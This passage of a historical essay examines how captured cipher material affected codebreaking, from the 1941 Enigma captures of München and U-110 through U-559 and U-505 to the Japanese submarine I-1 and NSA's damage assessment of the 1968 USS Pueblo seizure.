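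Birch's list dates HMS Somali's sinking of München to 9 May, the day the British boarded U-110. That date is probably a day or two too late, since München's papers reached Bletchley from northern waters on 10 May. The papers included the June general keys and the first copy of the weather short-signal book that Bletchley had seen.

Either capture would have given Hut 8 the June general keys before they came into force on 1 June, so München's three-day lead over U-110 made no practical difference. If München's crew had thrown their safe into the sea, Hut 8 would still have had the keys from U-110. Instead, U-110 supplied a spare copy, and Erskine credits the reading of June traffic to München.

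The keys worked from the first night. At 02.37 on 1 June, the Admiralty received by teleprinter a translation of a German message timed at 00.17. The two clocks may not have agreed, so the true delay is uncertain, but it was a few hours at most. With the daily keys and the bigram tables, Hut 8 could now decrypt messages the same way a German receiver did.

Decoding a signal could still take too long to save a ship. In the battle around another convoy later that month, the British intercepted a signal at 23.32 on 23 June and decoded it at 07.23 the next morning, according to *The Battle for Convoy HX133, 23-29 June 1941*. In those nearly eight hours, a U-boat at full speed on the surface could cover about 140 nautical miles. U-203 torpedoed and sank the Norwegian ship Soløy in the same battle. The new bigram tables may explain some of the delay, because after 15 June Hut 8 had to find starting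 positions with the EINS method until it had rebuilt enough of the tables.

München's weather book stayed useful much longer than her keys. U-boats in the Atlantic coded their weather observations with the same book, enciphered them on Enigma and sent them to shore. A German weather station then rebroadcast the data in a simpler cipher, which another section at Bletchley, Hut 10, had been reading since February 1941. With the book, Hut 8 could turn the rebroadcast data back into the code groups that the U-boat had enciphered. This gave it a dependable crib for the bombes until the Germans issued a new edition on 20 January 1942, more than eight months after the capture.

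Balme's case for the importance of the captured Enigma machine is much weaker than the case for the papers. He wrote that Britain already had the army and air force Enigma but had never had the naval one. But all three services used the same basic machine, and by the time of the boarding Hut 8 had held it and all eight naval rotors for nine months without being able to read current traffic. The captured machine could have served as a spare. Its absence from Birch's list proves nothing, because the list covers only documents, but Erskine does not credit the machine with any solutions.

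In the passage Balme quotes, Lewin instead credits U-110's settings, which he says ran to the end of June. That is closer to the truth, but he does not mention that München had supplied the same June settings or that the April settings had expired.

### Lauenburg and the end of the captured keys

The June keys expired at the end of the month, and the change of bigram tables on 15 June made it more urgent to obtain the next set. On 28 June the destroyer HMS Tartar caught a second weather ship, Lauenburg, near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen. Lauenburg's crew took to the boats when Tartar opened fire, and a boarding party found the July general keys. These reached Bletchley on 2 July, a day after they took effect. Birch later called the operation a "masterpiece of cooperation" between his section and the navy.

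He lists no officer keys from Lauenburg or München, so in July Hut 8 presumably had to solve officers' messages by its own methods again, without the help it had received from U-110 in June.

Captured keys let Hut 8 read Dolphin with little delay in June and July. From the beginning of August it broke the cipher by analysis, using what it had learned from those months' messages. It generally needed Banburismus only on the first day of each two-day rotor order. On the second day, a bombe with a good crib could find the settings in under 20 minutes.

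Two changes of bigram tables show how much the captured keys mattered. When the German navy changed the tables on 15 June, Hut 8 had the month's keys, so rebuilding the tables was simple. Erskine, following the wartime history by Hugh Alexander, who later ran Hut 8, estimates that without the keys Hut 8 would have taken about two months longer to start reading Dolphin messages soon after they were sent. In late November the German navy changed the tables again and introduced a new indicator book. Hut 8 had no captured keys for that month, and in early December Bletchley had to use all 12 of its working bombes, out of 16, to find the key for 30 November alone. Hut 8 could not resume Banburismus until January 1942, after the Royal Navy had captured the new book and tables from the patrol vessel Geier off Norway.

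Bletchley had only five bombes in June 1941, so the same setback would have been worse then, which supports Alexander's figure of two months. But München and U-110 both supplied the June keys that prevented the setback, so U-110 accounts for at most a share of those two months.

If Bulldog's crew had never boarded U-110, Hut 8 would still have had the general keys for June and July, a working set of Bach tables and the weather book. It would have read officers' messages late and lacked the tables for U-boats' short signals. It would also have had to reconstruct the indicator book by hand, which Erskine describes as laborious. Some delay in August seems likely, but no one can tell from the records how long it would have been.

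### How much shipping the decrypts saved

The Admiralty used decrypts mainly to route convoys around U-boats, which required knowing where the U-boats were before they found the convoy. The attack on convoy OB 318 shows why. At 15.50 on 7 May, when Hut 8 could not yet read current messages, the Admiralty warned the escort that a U-boat had probably reported the convoy about two hours before. The Admiralty could evidently recognise a sighting report without reading it. The convoy turned 28 degrees to starboard, but U-94 still torpedoed two ships at 21.15. From June the Admiralty could read the orders that sent U-boats to their patrol areas and keep convoys away from those areas.

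Balme supports his claim for U-110 with monthly figures for British shipping losses. These figures look impressive next to the dates when Hut 8 was reading Dolphin.

| Month in 1941 | Losses, thousand tons | How Hut 8 read Dolphin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 688 | Late |
| May | 511 | Late |
| June | 432 | Currently, with captured keys |
| July | 121 | Currently, with captured keys |
| August | 80 | By analysis |
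| September | 202 | By analysis |
| October | 156 | By analysis |
| November | 62 | By analysis, until new tables at the end of the month |
| December | 45 | With difficulty, without Banburismus |

He gives no source, and the table probably combines two different series. The figures up to July seem to cover losses from all causes, including aircraft, mines and surface ships, while those from August onwards seem to cover only losses to U-boats. If so, the table exaggerates the fall in losses.

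Even taken at face value, the figures show only a loose relationship between losses and success in codebreaking. Losses were still 432,000 tons in June, when Hut 8 read the traffic all month. They more than doubled between August and September, while Hut 8 was still reading the traffic, and were lowest in December, when it was having more trouble doing so than at any time since May. Convoys already at sea and inexperience with the new intelligence might explain the June losses, but something else must have affected the autumn figures.

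The best-known estimate is that rerouting saved 1.5 to 2 million tons of shipping in the second half of 1941. Historians usually trace figures of this size to Jürgen Rohwer, a German naval historian, and Hinsley gave a similar figure of about 1.5 million tons. Erskine calls the estimate "over-simplistic".

Spread over six months, the estimated saving of 1.5 to 2 million tons is roughly 250,000 to 333,000 tons a month. Actual losses in Balme's table averaged 111,000 tons a month from July to December. Adding the estimated saving to these losses gives 361,000 to 444,000 tons a month, compared with 432,000 in June. If the estimate is right, rerouting would account for at least three quarters of the fall from June's level, and possibly all of it. That leaves little of the fall to be explained by other causes, though several other things changed in 1941.

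The navy was already escorting convoys further out into the Atlantic. The naval report on the attacks on convoy OB 318 notes that the Germans had not expected to find warships still with it at 32 degrees west. They lost U-110 as a result, three weeks before Hut 8 could read any message on the day the Germans sent it.

New air bases in Iceland and the Faroes also extended the area that British aircraft could patrol, which forced U-boats to stay submerged, where they were slow. Balme's figures for October 1941 are good evidence that air patrols protected ships. U-boats and other attackers sank 32 ships that month, 14 of them more than 600 miles from Britain, beyond regular air cover, and 12 between 400 and 600 miles out, where cover was intermittent. They sank none within 400 miles of areas that aircraft patrolled. Balme does not account for the other six. Hut 8 was reading Dolphin throughout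 October, so decrypts cannot explain why the losses were concentrated outside air cover.

In the autumn Hitler moved a large part of the U-boat force to the Mediterranean and the approaches to Gibraltar. That move seems to explain the very low shipping losses of November and December better than any change at Bletchley.

There were also few U-boats to avoid, about 20 in the North Atlantic according to Erskine, when Hut 8 began to read Dolphin messages soon after they were sent. A convoy had a fair chance of missing them all by luck, so historians cannot credit the decrypts with every safe crossing. But the Admiralty could steer convoys around 20 U-boats much more easily than around 100, which made good intelligence about each one more valuable.

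Erskine's own figure for the shipping saved is "hundreds of thousands of tons", which seems the safest reading of the evidence. Even 300,000 tons would be more than 50 ships at the average size of those that U-boats hit in OB 318, about 5,700 tons. The saving came from the June and July keys together and from Hut 8's work after July. U-110's share came from what its short-signal book and officer keys added to the June messages, and from the work that its indicator book spared Hut 8 until November. Nobody has estimated that share in tons, and the surviving figures are too coarse to allow it.

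## Keeping a capture secret, and what the owner did, 1941 to 1945

The June officer keys from U-110 reached Bletchley on 13 May 1941, 19 days before they came into force, and expired on 30 June. If German naval headquarters had ordered a change during those seven weeks, the captured keys would have been useless for any message sent afterwards. A captured key is therefore most useful when its owner thinks it went down with the ship. The German navy printed its key sheets in soluble ink, so a sinking normally appeared to have destroyed them.

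An owner who learns of a capture may also redesign his ciphers. The German navy understood this from its own codebreaking, which at times let it read Allied convoy messages. Its weekly intelligence bulletin warned that an enemy who found out about it would change his ciphers and destroy months or even years of work. Allied forces captured a June 1944 issue in Italy, according to *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a study by OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreakers.

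### How the British hid the capture of U-110

HMS Aubrietia picked up U-110's crew while Balme's party was still working aboard the submarine, according to a photograph caption in U-boat Archive's *U-110 was captured by HM Ships Bulldog, Broadway and Arbretia*. *List of all U-boats* states that the navy took the 32 survivors to Iceland and swore everyone involved to secrecy.

Prisoners could endanger the secret because news from them sometimes reached Germany. When the British questioned survivors of two other U-boats that spring, men who had recently been at Kiel gave away very little. The interrogators' report, published by U-boat Archive, suggests this was probably because an escaped prisoner had got home and described British methods in full.

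The cover name "Primrose" offered little protection. The Western Approaches letter of 18 June, under the subject "Operation Primrose", names U-110 and congratulates Bulldog on capturing her. Secrecy depended on who saw such letters and on several hundred sailors keeping quiet. One of them, an ordinary seaman in Bulldog, wrote about the codebooks in his diary. According to the IWM catalogue entry, when the ship reached Iceland he also talked in Spanish with one of U-110's crew about how the war would end. He had the chance to give the secret away then, though nothing suggests that he did.

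The United States was still neutral in May 1941, but after it entered the war the British gave its codebreakers a copy of the German indicator book. Birch's list of captures from June 1944 was probably a reply to a question from the US Navy. American codebreakers therefore knew about U-110, but the public did not. Stephen Roskill, Britain's official historian of the naval war, kept to the story that she had sunk without being captured. He revealed the capture only in 1959, after exaggerated claims about an American capture of a U-boat annoyed him, according to the publisher's description of his book *The Secret Capture*.

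The British did not hide every capture. In September 1941 newspapers reported that aircraft had guarded a surrendered U-boat, U-570, until a warship arrived. One flying boat circled the submarine for eight hours, according to Papers Past's *Aircraft's Prize*. The U-boat's crew had plenty of time to destroy their papers, so the British had less to protect. In May 1942 the Admiralty ordered ships to keep any capture secret, if necessary by sinking the prize.

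### What German inquiries concluded

The German navy investigated the security of Enigma several times. It generally blamed its losses on radar, direction-finding or traitors. When it suspected that the Allies were reading its messages, it assumed they had obtained the keys.

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and from 1943 the whole navy, was not fully convinced that Enigma was secure. In late April 1943 the navy's codebreakers decrypted an Allied report that placed five U-boats within 150 miles of a point in the Atlantic. U-boats had been taking on supplies there, and none had used its radio for several days. Weapons and Warfare recounts that Dönitz called this "disquieting". He had reason to worry, since direction-finding could not locate a boat that did not transmit. A few days later, partly for other reasons, he dismissed his head of communications, Maertens, who had kept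 reassuring him about Enigma.

More evidence arrived that summer. Naval staff checked their recent meeting points at sea and found that Allied forces had turned up at every one in early August, according to Meyer's article for NSA, *Der Fall WICHER*. The same month, German military intelligence passed on a report from an agent in the Navy Department in Washington that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats. Naval headquarters left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason. In March 1944 the Allies sank two more vessels at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean, which caused another crisis. The navy eventually conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but thought this possible only if the Allies had obtained all the cipher material.

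There were several reasons for this mistake:

- Enigma had an enormous number of possible settings. Miller, who calculated the number for NSA, thinks this partly explains German confidence.
- The navy's rules for Enigma dealt with capture and betrayal. They covered safes, soluble ink and who could see the machine, but made no allowance for codebreaking, as the US Navy's codebreakers noted in a manual published as Crypto Cellar Research's *R.I.P. 401* (1944).
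- Radar and direction-finding really were sinking U-boats. The Allies also tried to have an aircraft sight a target before they attacked it, though they did not always do so at meeting points.
- Different departments held different pieces of evidence. In 1939 the German army found decrypts showing that Polish codebreakers had read Enigma. The naval command apparently never heard about them, and the armed forces high command did not see the agent's report from Washington.

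Ratcliff is harsher in *Search for Security*. After studying several of the surviving investigations, she concludes that the investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. Meyer thinks the Germans were more suspicious than they admitted after the war, because from 1943 they acted as if they knew the Allies were attacking Enigma with machines.

Both views can be right. What the German navy did during the war is better evidence of its suspicions than what captured officers said later, and it did tighten its procedures a great deal. But most of the new precautions would have helped only against stolen keys. In 1944 the navy told a young lieutenant, Frowein, to study whether Enigma could be broken. Within a few months he showed that a crib of 50 letters was enough to break it. The navy ordered changes to the rotors, but too late to matter. It had people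 who could find the weakness, and a similar study in 1941 might have done the Allies great harm.

### How far German changes set the codebreakers back

The German navy changed its ciphers many times, sometimes routinely and sometimes because it suspected a loss. The table compares the main changes. The times for 1941 to 1943 come from Erskine, and the one for 1944 comes from Crypto Cellar Research.

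| Date | Change | Effect on the codebreakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 June 1941 | New bigram tables | Little delay, because Hut 8 had captured keys |
| 29 November 1941 | New bigram tables and indicator book | No Banburismus until January |
| 20 January and 1 February 1942 | New weather book, then a four-rotor Enigma for Shark | No current Shark messages until 13 December |
| 10 March 1943 | Another new weather book | Nine days without Shark |
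| 1 July 1943 | A second fourth rotor and reflector for Shark | First July key solved on 19 July |
| Mid-1944 | "Venus", an emergency change of keys | Solved in under an hour |

If the navy thought an enemy had its current keys, it could bring the next set into force early. This would have been a poor response to the captures of May 1941, because München and U-110 were both carrying the June keys.

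The alternative was the code-word procedure, which altered the existing keys. Headquarters sent a code word and a number, and officers used them to work out how far to shift each part of the printed key. The Crypto Cellar Research manual gives an example from 15 November 1943, when the code word was Bellatrix. The officers looked up the number in their navigational tables and took the last three digits of the answer, which were 3, 6 and 8.

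1. They added 3 to each rotor number, starting again at 1 after 8. Rotor order 7-1-4 became 2-4-7.
2. They moved the three ring settings forward by six letters. O, H and T became U, N and Z.
3. They moved both ends of every plugboard lead forward by eight letters. A lead from B to F now ran from J to N.

Knowing this procedure helped an enemy only if he also had the printed key. He then had only eight possible rotor orders and 26 plugboard variants to try, or 208 combinations. At the 1941 rate of 50 runs a day, one bombe could test eight rotor orders in under four hours. The procedure therefore gave the least protection after a capture, which was when the navy had intended it to be used. A separate shift for each rotor would have allowed all 336 rotor orders, 42 times as many.

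The navy also began using the procedure routinely, which gave the codebreakers practice. When the navy introduced Venus at the time of the Allied invasion of France, the Americans guessed that the numbers again came from navigational tables.

Another precaution relied on what a crew knew about each other. To set up one officers' message, a U-boat crew had to use the third letter of the first name of a lieutenant's mother and the first digit of a seaman's street address, among other things. An enemy who had captured every paper on board would still have needed the crew to supply these details. It was a clever defence against theft, but it didn't address the weaknesses that let codebreakers solve Enigma without captured papers.

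New bigram tables did more damage, because nobody could calculate them from the old ones. They were also harder to introduce, which may be why the navy changed them only four times between June 1941 and the end of the war. It never replaced the indicator book that came into force in November 1941, although the British captured a copy within a month.

### The Shark blackout and U-559

The most damaging changes came early in 1942. On 20 January the navy issued a new weather short-signal book, so Hut 8 could no longer turn the rebroadcast weather data into cribs. On 1 February Atlantic U-boats began to use a four-rotor Enigma for Shark. The extra rotor did not turn during a message, but it could be set to any of 26 positions. Banburismus was now hopeless because, by Erskine's calculation, it would have needed about 7,800 messages a day.

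Hut 8 had worked out the wiring of the new rotor and reflector by the end of 1941, before Shark used them. German designers had made this easier. With the extra rotor in one position, the two together behaved exactly like the old reflector, so a four-rotor machine could exchange messages with three-rotor ones. Even so, for more than ten months Hut 8 could not read current Shark messages, because it had lost its cribs and had too few bombes to test 26 times as many settings.

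On 30 October 1942 British destroyers and aircraft forced U-559 to the surface north-east of Port Said. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, recovered the new weather book and the short-signal book. Fasson and Grazier were trying to save equipment, almost certainly the four-rotor Enigma, when the submarine suddenly sank and they drowned.

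Hut 8 did not need the machine that the two men died trying to recover. But an Admiralty order had told the fleet that "every effort should be made to capture" an Enigma, even after Hut 8 had solved the wiring. Erskine doesn't know why. The officers who drafted the order may not have known what Hut 8 had achieved, in which case secrecy about codebreaking contributed to the two deaths.

With the weather book, Hut 8 could again make cribs from the rebroadcast reports. U-boats also sent their weather signals with the fourth rotor in the position that made the machine work like the old three-rotor one, so the existing bombes could solve them. Hut 8 then had to try only 26 positions of the fourth rotor to read the day's ordinary messages. It broke back into Shark on 13 December.

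The papers from U-559 took 25 days to reach Hut 8, and nobody has explained why. The weather book among them went out of force on 10 March 1943, 131 days after the capture, so the delay lost almost a fifth of the time in which it could have been used.

When the March change approached, Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might lose Shark for months. It was back within nine days, thanks to the short-signal book from U-559, which was still in force. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, reconstructs the method with invented signals:

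1. A U-boat sighted a convoy and sent a report of 22 letters. British direction-finding stations took a bearing, which showed which convoy it had found.
2. The Admiralty knew where the convoy was. Hut 8 converted the position into the German map grid and looked up the code groups for the sighting, position, course and speed. This gave it 20 of the 22 letters as a crib.
3. A captured list showed which rotor starting position went with each indicator. Hut 8 could therefore line up several reports from the same day and combine their cribs for the bombe.

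Hut 8 used this material to solve Shark for 90 of the 112 days from 10 March to 30 June, though some solutions came a week or more late. The German navy had replaced one captured book and left the other in use.

The delay in July 1943 was partly the Allies' fault. They had already captured the second version of the fourth rotor and its reflector in North Africa, but had not sent them to England because someone thought Bletchley had all the rotors it needed, so Hut 8 had to work out the wiring again by analysis.

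### Raids the Allies avoided, and the risk with U-505

During the 1942 blackout the British could have planned a raid specifically to seize Shark papers. Erskine reports that they apparently decided against it because the Germans might have guessed the purpose and changed Dolphin too. The British were still reading Dolphin, and they had learned from the new Shark machine how much they could lose. If the German navy had given its other ships four-rotor machines at the same time, Bletchley might have lost both ciphers.

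This was arguably too cautious. The Germans had not replaced the papers that the British took from Geier during a raid on Norway in December 1941. Meyer questions the general rule that an enemy who learns its codes have been broken will put an end to the codebreaking. After finding the Polish decrypts in 1939, the Germans tightened their procedures but kept Enigma. But nobody in 1942 could have known that German inquiries would keep reaching the wrong conclusion, and a raid might have failed to find the right books. The British got what they needed from U-559 in an ordinary submarine hunt, without a special raid.

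The Americans took a larger risk on 4 June 1944, two days before the Normandy landings. A US Navy group under Captain Daniel Gallery forced the German submarine U-505 to the surface off West Africa, boarded her and towed her across the Atlantic to Bermuda. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, was reportedly furious. If a German submarine, aircraft or agent had seen the tow, the German navy might have changed its ciphers just as the invasion began. The Americans swore Gallery's sailors to secrecy and held the German crew apart from other prisoners. The German navy assumed U-505 had sunk.

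U-505 carried two Enigma machines and 36 cipher documents, according to the inventory in the Crypto Cellar Research manual. One document contained the German instructions for protecting ciphers after a loss of cipher material. But the codebreakers were already reading most U-boat traffic by then, so the papers could save them work but not transform their position as the 1941 and 1942 captures had. The boat's acoustic torpedoes were probably a more novel prize. Removing the papers and torpedoes and then sinking the boat would have kept most of the intelligence at much less risk.

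### I-1, a loss the owner knew about

On 29 January 1943 two small New Zealand warships, Kiwi and Moa, drove the Japanese submarine I-1 onto a reef off Guadalcanal. Many of her crew reached Japanese forces ashore, so the Japanese navy soon knew where she was and what she carried. The survivors had buried some codebooks on land but left others in the wreck. The Japanese tried and failed to destroy the wreck with explosives and air attacks. Allied divers recovered some of the books.

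The Japanese navy assumed that the enemy had its codes and issued replacements. Accounts differ on how many codebooks the Allies recovered and how complete the replacement was. Any withdrawn books could still help the Americans read messages they had already intercepted, but not new ones.

The change did not protect Japanese messages for long. On 14 April, eleven weeks after the loss, American codebreakers read much of a message giving the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Japanese fleet. American fighters shot down his aircraft four days later. Japan had changed its books but kept the same kind of system, in which clerks looked up number groups in a codebook and disguised them by adding other numbers. The Americans had been breaking that system since before I-1 ran aground and could continue without her books.

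## What North Korea took from USS Pueblo in 1968

North Korea seized the American spy ship USS Pueblo on 23 January 1968. The United States knew of the loss at once, as Japan had known about the loss of its submarine I-1, and within a day it told its forces to stop using the ship's main cipher keys. But it could not cancel the information in the ship's files, which recorded which foreign signals American intelligence could intercept, what it had learned from them and what it still wanted to find out.

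### The seizure

Pueblo left Sasebo in Japan on 10 January on her first intelligence patrol. Her main task was to intercept North Korean military radio and locate coastal radars. She also had orders to watch Soviet warships in the Tsushima Strait. American planners expected little danger because another spy ship, USS Banner, had followed the same route about a year before. According to NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*, Banner was harassed but carried on.

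Shortly before noon on 23 January, a North Korean submarine chaser approached Pueblo off the port of Wonsan. Three torpedo boats and two MiG fighters arrived half an hour later. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *USS PUEBLO Assault* places Pueblo in international waters, 15.8 miles from the nearest land. The North Koreans opened fire, killed one sailor and took the ship. They released the other 82 men on 23 December, after the United States signed an apology that it publicly repudiated.

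### The failed destruction

The Navy had put 30 signals intelligence specialists aboard. They worked in an operations room full of receivers and kept spare copies and less urgent files in an administrative office. Only men with the right clearance could enter either room, so the specialists did not always lock papers in the safes.

The crew was ordered fairly early to prepare for emergency destruction, but did not start destroying material until the North Koreans opened fire. That left them 20 to 40 minutes, according to NSA's final report of March 1969, *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo*. Better linguists might have gained them more time. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) reports NSA's view that qualified Korean speakers would have realised, 20 minutes before the first shots, that the patrol boats were manoeuvring to fire. The two linguists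 aboard were too rusty to follow fast radio talk.

NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo, Vol. I* describes what happened next, based on interviews with the crew after they came home. The men lit fires in two or three waste bins in the passageway outside the operations room, but smoke filled the rooms, so they moved the bins out on deck. They packed almost everything from the office into weighted bags, and used laundry bags and mattress covers when those ran out.

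They threw one weighted bag overboard before gunfire made it too dangerous to continue. They were then ordered not to throw any more, partly because the water was only 34 fathoms (about 62 metres) deep and the specialists believed that Navy rules required 100. Instead, they tore up papers and scattered them on the deck. They also emptied some of the laundry bags into the passageway to burn the contents, but nobody lit the heap, and other bags stayed full. The men stopped when the North Koreans boarded, although some time passed before any boarders entered those rooms.

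Nobody could say what was in the one bag that went overboard. North Korea claimed to have recovered it, and Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) cites a CIA report of August 1968 that divers had brought up gear the crew had thrown into the sea, so the worry about shallow water was reasonable. Still, recovering papers from the seabed would have taken the North Koreans more effort than picking them up in a passageway.

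NSA estimated that North Korea got between 50 and 80 per cent of the classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how much of the torn paper the North Koreans could put back together.

The crew did even less damage to the equipment. Eleven men at various times attacked it in a cramped room with fire axes, sledgehammers, small hammers and chair legs. Smashing the front panels jammed the receivers in their racks, so the men could not pull them out to reach the parts inside. Some of them thought the equipment "looked pretty well smashed up". NSA estimated that only about 5 per cent was destroyed beyond repair or use, and noted that the North Koreans had also captured spare parts and maintenance manuals. The interrogators were later most interested in the worst-damaged receivers.

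The ship also carried too much paper, because several organisations had supplied her independently and each had estimated her needs generously. NSA's inventory lists two working aids that she carried in duplicate. The crew burned the copies in the operations room, but nobody knew what had happened to the ones in the office.

### Why the files mattered more than the receivers

The individual receivers were not classified, but how the Navy had combined them and which signals it had assigned to each operator were sensitive. The North Koreans could learn both from the papers and the crew. The papers also showed which foreign communications the Americans had managed to exploit, information the receivers could not provide.

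Military radio stations identify themselves by call signs, which they may change so that listeners lose track of them. An analyst who works out the system behind the changes can keep following a unit without reading its messages. Mobley reports that Pueblo's papers contained such solutions for North Korean forces, along with diagrams of their radio networks. A North Korean officer who found one would know which call-sign system to replace. Without the papers, he would have had to guess or replace every system, including those the Americans had not yet solved.

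NSA counted about 397 signals intelligence documents aboard. The table gives the main kinds of paper, including some that were not on any inventory.

| Papers aboard | How many | What a captor could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical instructions | 58 | How American stations searched for, recorded and labelled signals |
| Technical reports | 33 | What analysts had worked out about particular foreign communications |
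| Collection requirements | About 90 (NSA) or 126 (Mobley) | What the United States wanted to know, and what it already knew |
| Broadcast messages | 7,000 to 8,000 | Nearly three weeks of intelligence reports, many on Southeast Asia |
| Personal notebooks | Those of at least eight men | Course notes, radar flash cards and details of the Soviet air force |
| Service records | No count | Where each man had trained and worked |

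The number of documents captured is a poor measure of the damage. NSA judged that the loss of a Russian dictionary sorted in reverse alphabetical order did no harm. It thought the loss of a manual on training Morse operators was only slightly damaging, since most countries knew that others intercepted Morse. But it considered the loss of a guide to searching for unfamiliar signals serious, because the guide explained how ships like Pueblo conducted these searches.

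Only 55 of the 397 documents dealt with intercepting North Korean signals. Much of the rest concerned the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam. North Korea could use those 55 directly, but the others were far more useful to its allies, who could recognise their own networks in them. The value of the capture therefore depended heavily on whether North Korea shared the documents.

### What a list of questions gives away

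The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency issued the collection requirements, which listed what collectors should look for. Lieutenant Stephen Harris, the officer in charge of the specialists, had been reviewing most of Pueblo's set and had put them in his desk drawer, where the North Koreans probably found them intact. NSA's itemised list supports its own count of about 90 rather than Mobley's higher one. Only a handful of the titles NSA has released mention North Korea, while far more concern Soviet radars, missiles and naval communications.

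A request for intelligence can reveal what an agency knows and what it doesn't. If an agency asks for the range of a certain radar, anyone who reads the request learns that the agency knows about the radar but not its range, and wants to find out. One of Pueblo's intelligence requirements was titled "Function and Nature of CROSS UP". NSA has blacked out the words that would explain what CROSS UP was, but a Soviet or Chinese officer who recognised it from the full text would have learned that the Americans had detected it and did not understand it.

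North Korea photographed some of the captured papers for publicity, and NSA obtained copies of the pictures. NSA's *Assessment of the Loss of the USS Pueblo* (1968) reports that most of the intelligence requirements the agency could identify had two main parts, a description of the information wanted and a summary of what the United States already had. A Soviet reader could compare that summary with the truth and see which Soviet secrets had leaked. If he found a mistake in it, he would also know which false belief was worth encouraging.

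Some of the captured intelligence requirements, such as the one titled "New, Unusual, or Unidentified Radar Signals", would have told an adversary little, because any intelligence service wants that information. The damage came from the specific requirements, which NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, a draft history, concludes "identified gaps in U.S. knowledge".

North Korea published photographs, whereas the British had kept their capture of U-110 secret. North Korea probably lost little by publishing them, since the United States could not undo the disclosure of what it knew.

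### Nearly three weeks of other people's messages

The Navy broadcast intelligence reports by radio to its forces in the western Pacific. Pueblo's machines printed these reports whether or not they concerned the ship, and the crew kept the rolls. The rolls for 5 to 23 January held 7,000 to 8,000 messages. About 40 items dealt with North Korea. NSA used some 3,500 of the messages to assess the damage to its work on North Vietnam.

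The United States had its own copies of nearly all these messages, so it could study what North Korea now held without relying on anyone's memory. *Damage Assessment of the Compromise of Operational Intelligence Broadcast Messages*, dated 17 March 1969, presents the study by a joint team from the CIA, DIA and U.S. Navy, Air Force and Army. The team lacked only the traffic for 8 and 9 January.

Much of the material, such as schedules of the targets and times of American air raids, was out of date within days, but other details remained useful. The time stamps showed how quickly the Americans could turn an intercept into a warning for a pilot. Reports from prisoners gave both the date of capture and the date of the information, so a North Vietnamese officer could work out that his captured soldiers were talking readily. The messages also named dozens of people with access to signals intelligence,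 and the team recommended warning them that they might become targets.

A North Vietnamese reader could also learn from what the American reports left out. He knew what his own forces had done that January, so if nearly three weeks of reports did not mention a large movement, the Americans had probably missed it.

The messages taken from the Pueblo showed that the Americans had correctly identified two divisions moving towards their base at Khe Sanh and knew about the temporary way stations serving them. But the Americans had missed a very large movement of replacement soldiers, who were then travelling south in groups. Two of the groups' numbers appeared in the messages, but nothing in them suggested the Americans realised that every group had a number and that the number revealed its destination. The Americans also knew of the main organisation transporting supplies in Laos, but not of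 its elaborate system of depots and work camps.

About a month after Pueblo's capture, American signals intelligence made a breakthrough on North Vietnamese troop movements. The joint team called it "extremely fortunate" that the captured messages predated the breakthrough. The messages might even have misled Hanoi. A North Vietnamese officer who read them in February would have concluded that the Americans understood little about how his troops moved south, and the messages could not have shown him that this was no longer true by March.

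The team also doubted that North Vietnam could do much about the weaknesses it found. Air-defence controllers had to talk quickly, and coding by hand would have slowed them down. Automatic encryption equipment was expensive and slow to install. The team expected some "tightening up", such as better training for radio operators and more frequency changes. Even that could have lost the Americans useful material, as about 2,500 of the messages contained intercepted weather data, which American aircraft relied on over Southeast Asia.

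The Communist forces in Vietnam began the Tet Offensive on 30 January, a week after the seizure, but they had been preparing since October, and a week was hardly enough time to translate thousands of messages and act on them. The team concluded that the loss had not affected the ground war.

### Eleven months of interrogation

North Korea had also captured the people who could explain the papers, and it used violence to make them talk. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Navy concluded that the abuse was systematic and officially sanctioned, and that the guards limited it to avoid killing or permanently injuring anyone. Interrogators questioned some of the specialists as many as 20 times, for hours at a time.

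The North Korean interrogators used the crew's service records to decide whom to question about each subject. Pueblo was the crew's permanent posting, so the ship carried their personnel files, examination papers and workbooks from earlier jobs. When a record showed that a man had attended a course, the interrogators asked him about its subject.

The North Koreans learned from the crew about places far from Korea. The men sketched the layout of American listening stations and the organisation of NSA, and said that NSA employed 5,000 to 6,000 people. In one case the North Koreans produced their own chart of a base, probably by combining drawings from several men, and used it to question others. Most of the men individually revealed fairly little about the listening stations, but NSA thought that someone who put all the answers together could reconstruct the worldwide network.

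The personal notebooks helped in the same way. Specialists had compiled them for their work and for promotion examinations, often using material from previous postings. NSA considered them probably the most damaging of the papers that were not on any inventory. During the emergency the crew started to tear them up but soon turned to the broadcast rolls instead. Nobody had recorded what the notebooks contained, so NSA had to ask each man what he remembered writing.

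The men did not always tell the truth. The North Koreans were falsely told that one type of receiver tracked American satellites, and some men apparently gave away minor facts to steer the questions away from sensitive ones. But lying was risky when the interrogator might have the relevant manual. NSA thought the captured papers gave the North Koreans an easy way to judge how much each man was cooperating.

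North Korea sent specialists who seemed highly competent to ask the crew about the ship's cipher machines, and the maintenance technicians explained how these worked. NSA estimated that this saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis, but said the technicians had apparently revealed nothing that they could not eventually have learned from the equipment and manuals. But questioning the men about their earlier postings and training provided details that were not available from anything else aboard.

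NSA treated the interrogators' questions as evidence of what North Korea wanted to know. They asked, for example, what cover names such as CLICKBEETLE and DRAMBUIE meant, which suggests that they were reading the captured papers closely but had not understood everything.

This is the weakest part of the evidence, as NSA acknowledged. Its teams interviewed the men between 26 December 1968 and 10 January 1969 about conversations over eleven months. The men also had reasons to play down what they had said and exaggerate what they had destroyed. Ten days after the interviews ended, a naval court of inquiry opened. It recommended courts martial for Harris and the captain, Commander Bucher, partly for failing to destroy classified material. The Secretary of the Navy dismissed the charges, saying the crew had suffered enough. But the intelligence interviews were privileged, which should have made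 it easier for the men to be frank, and NSA did not simply accept their accounts of how well they had wrecked the equipment.

### How much harm the loss did

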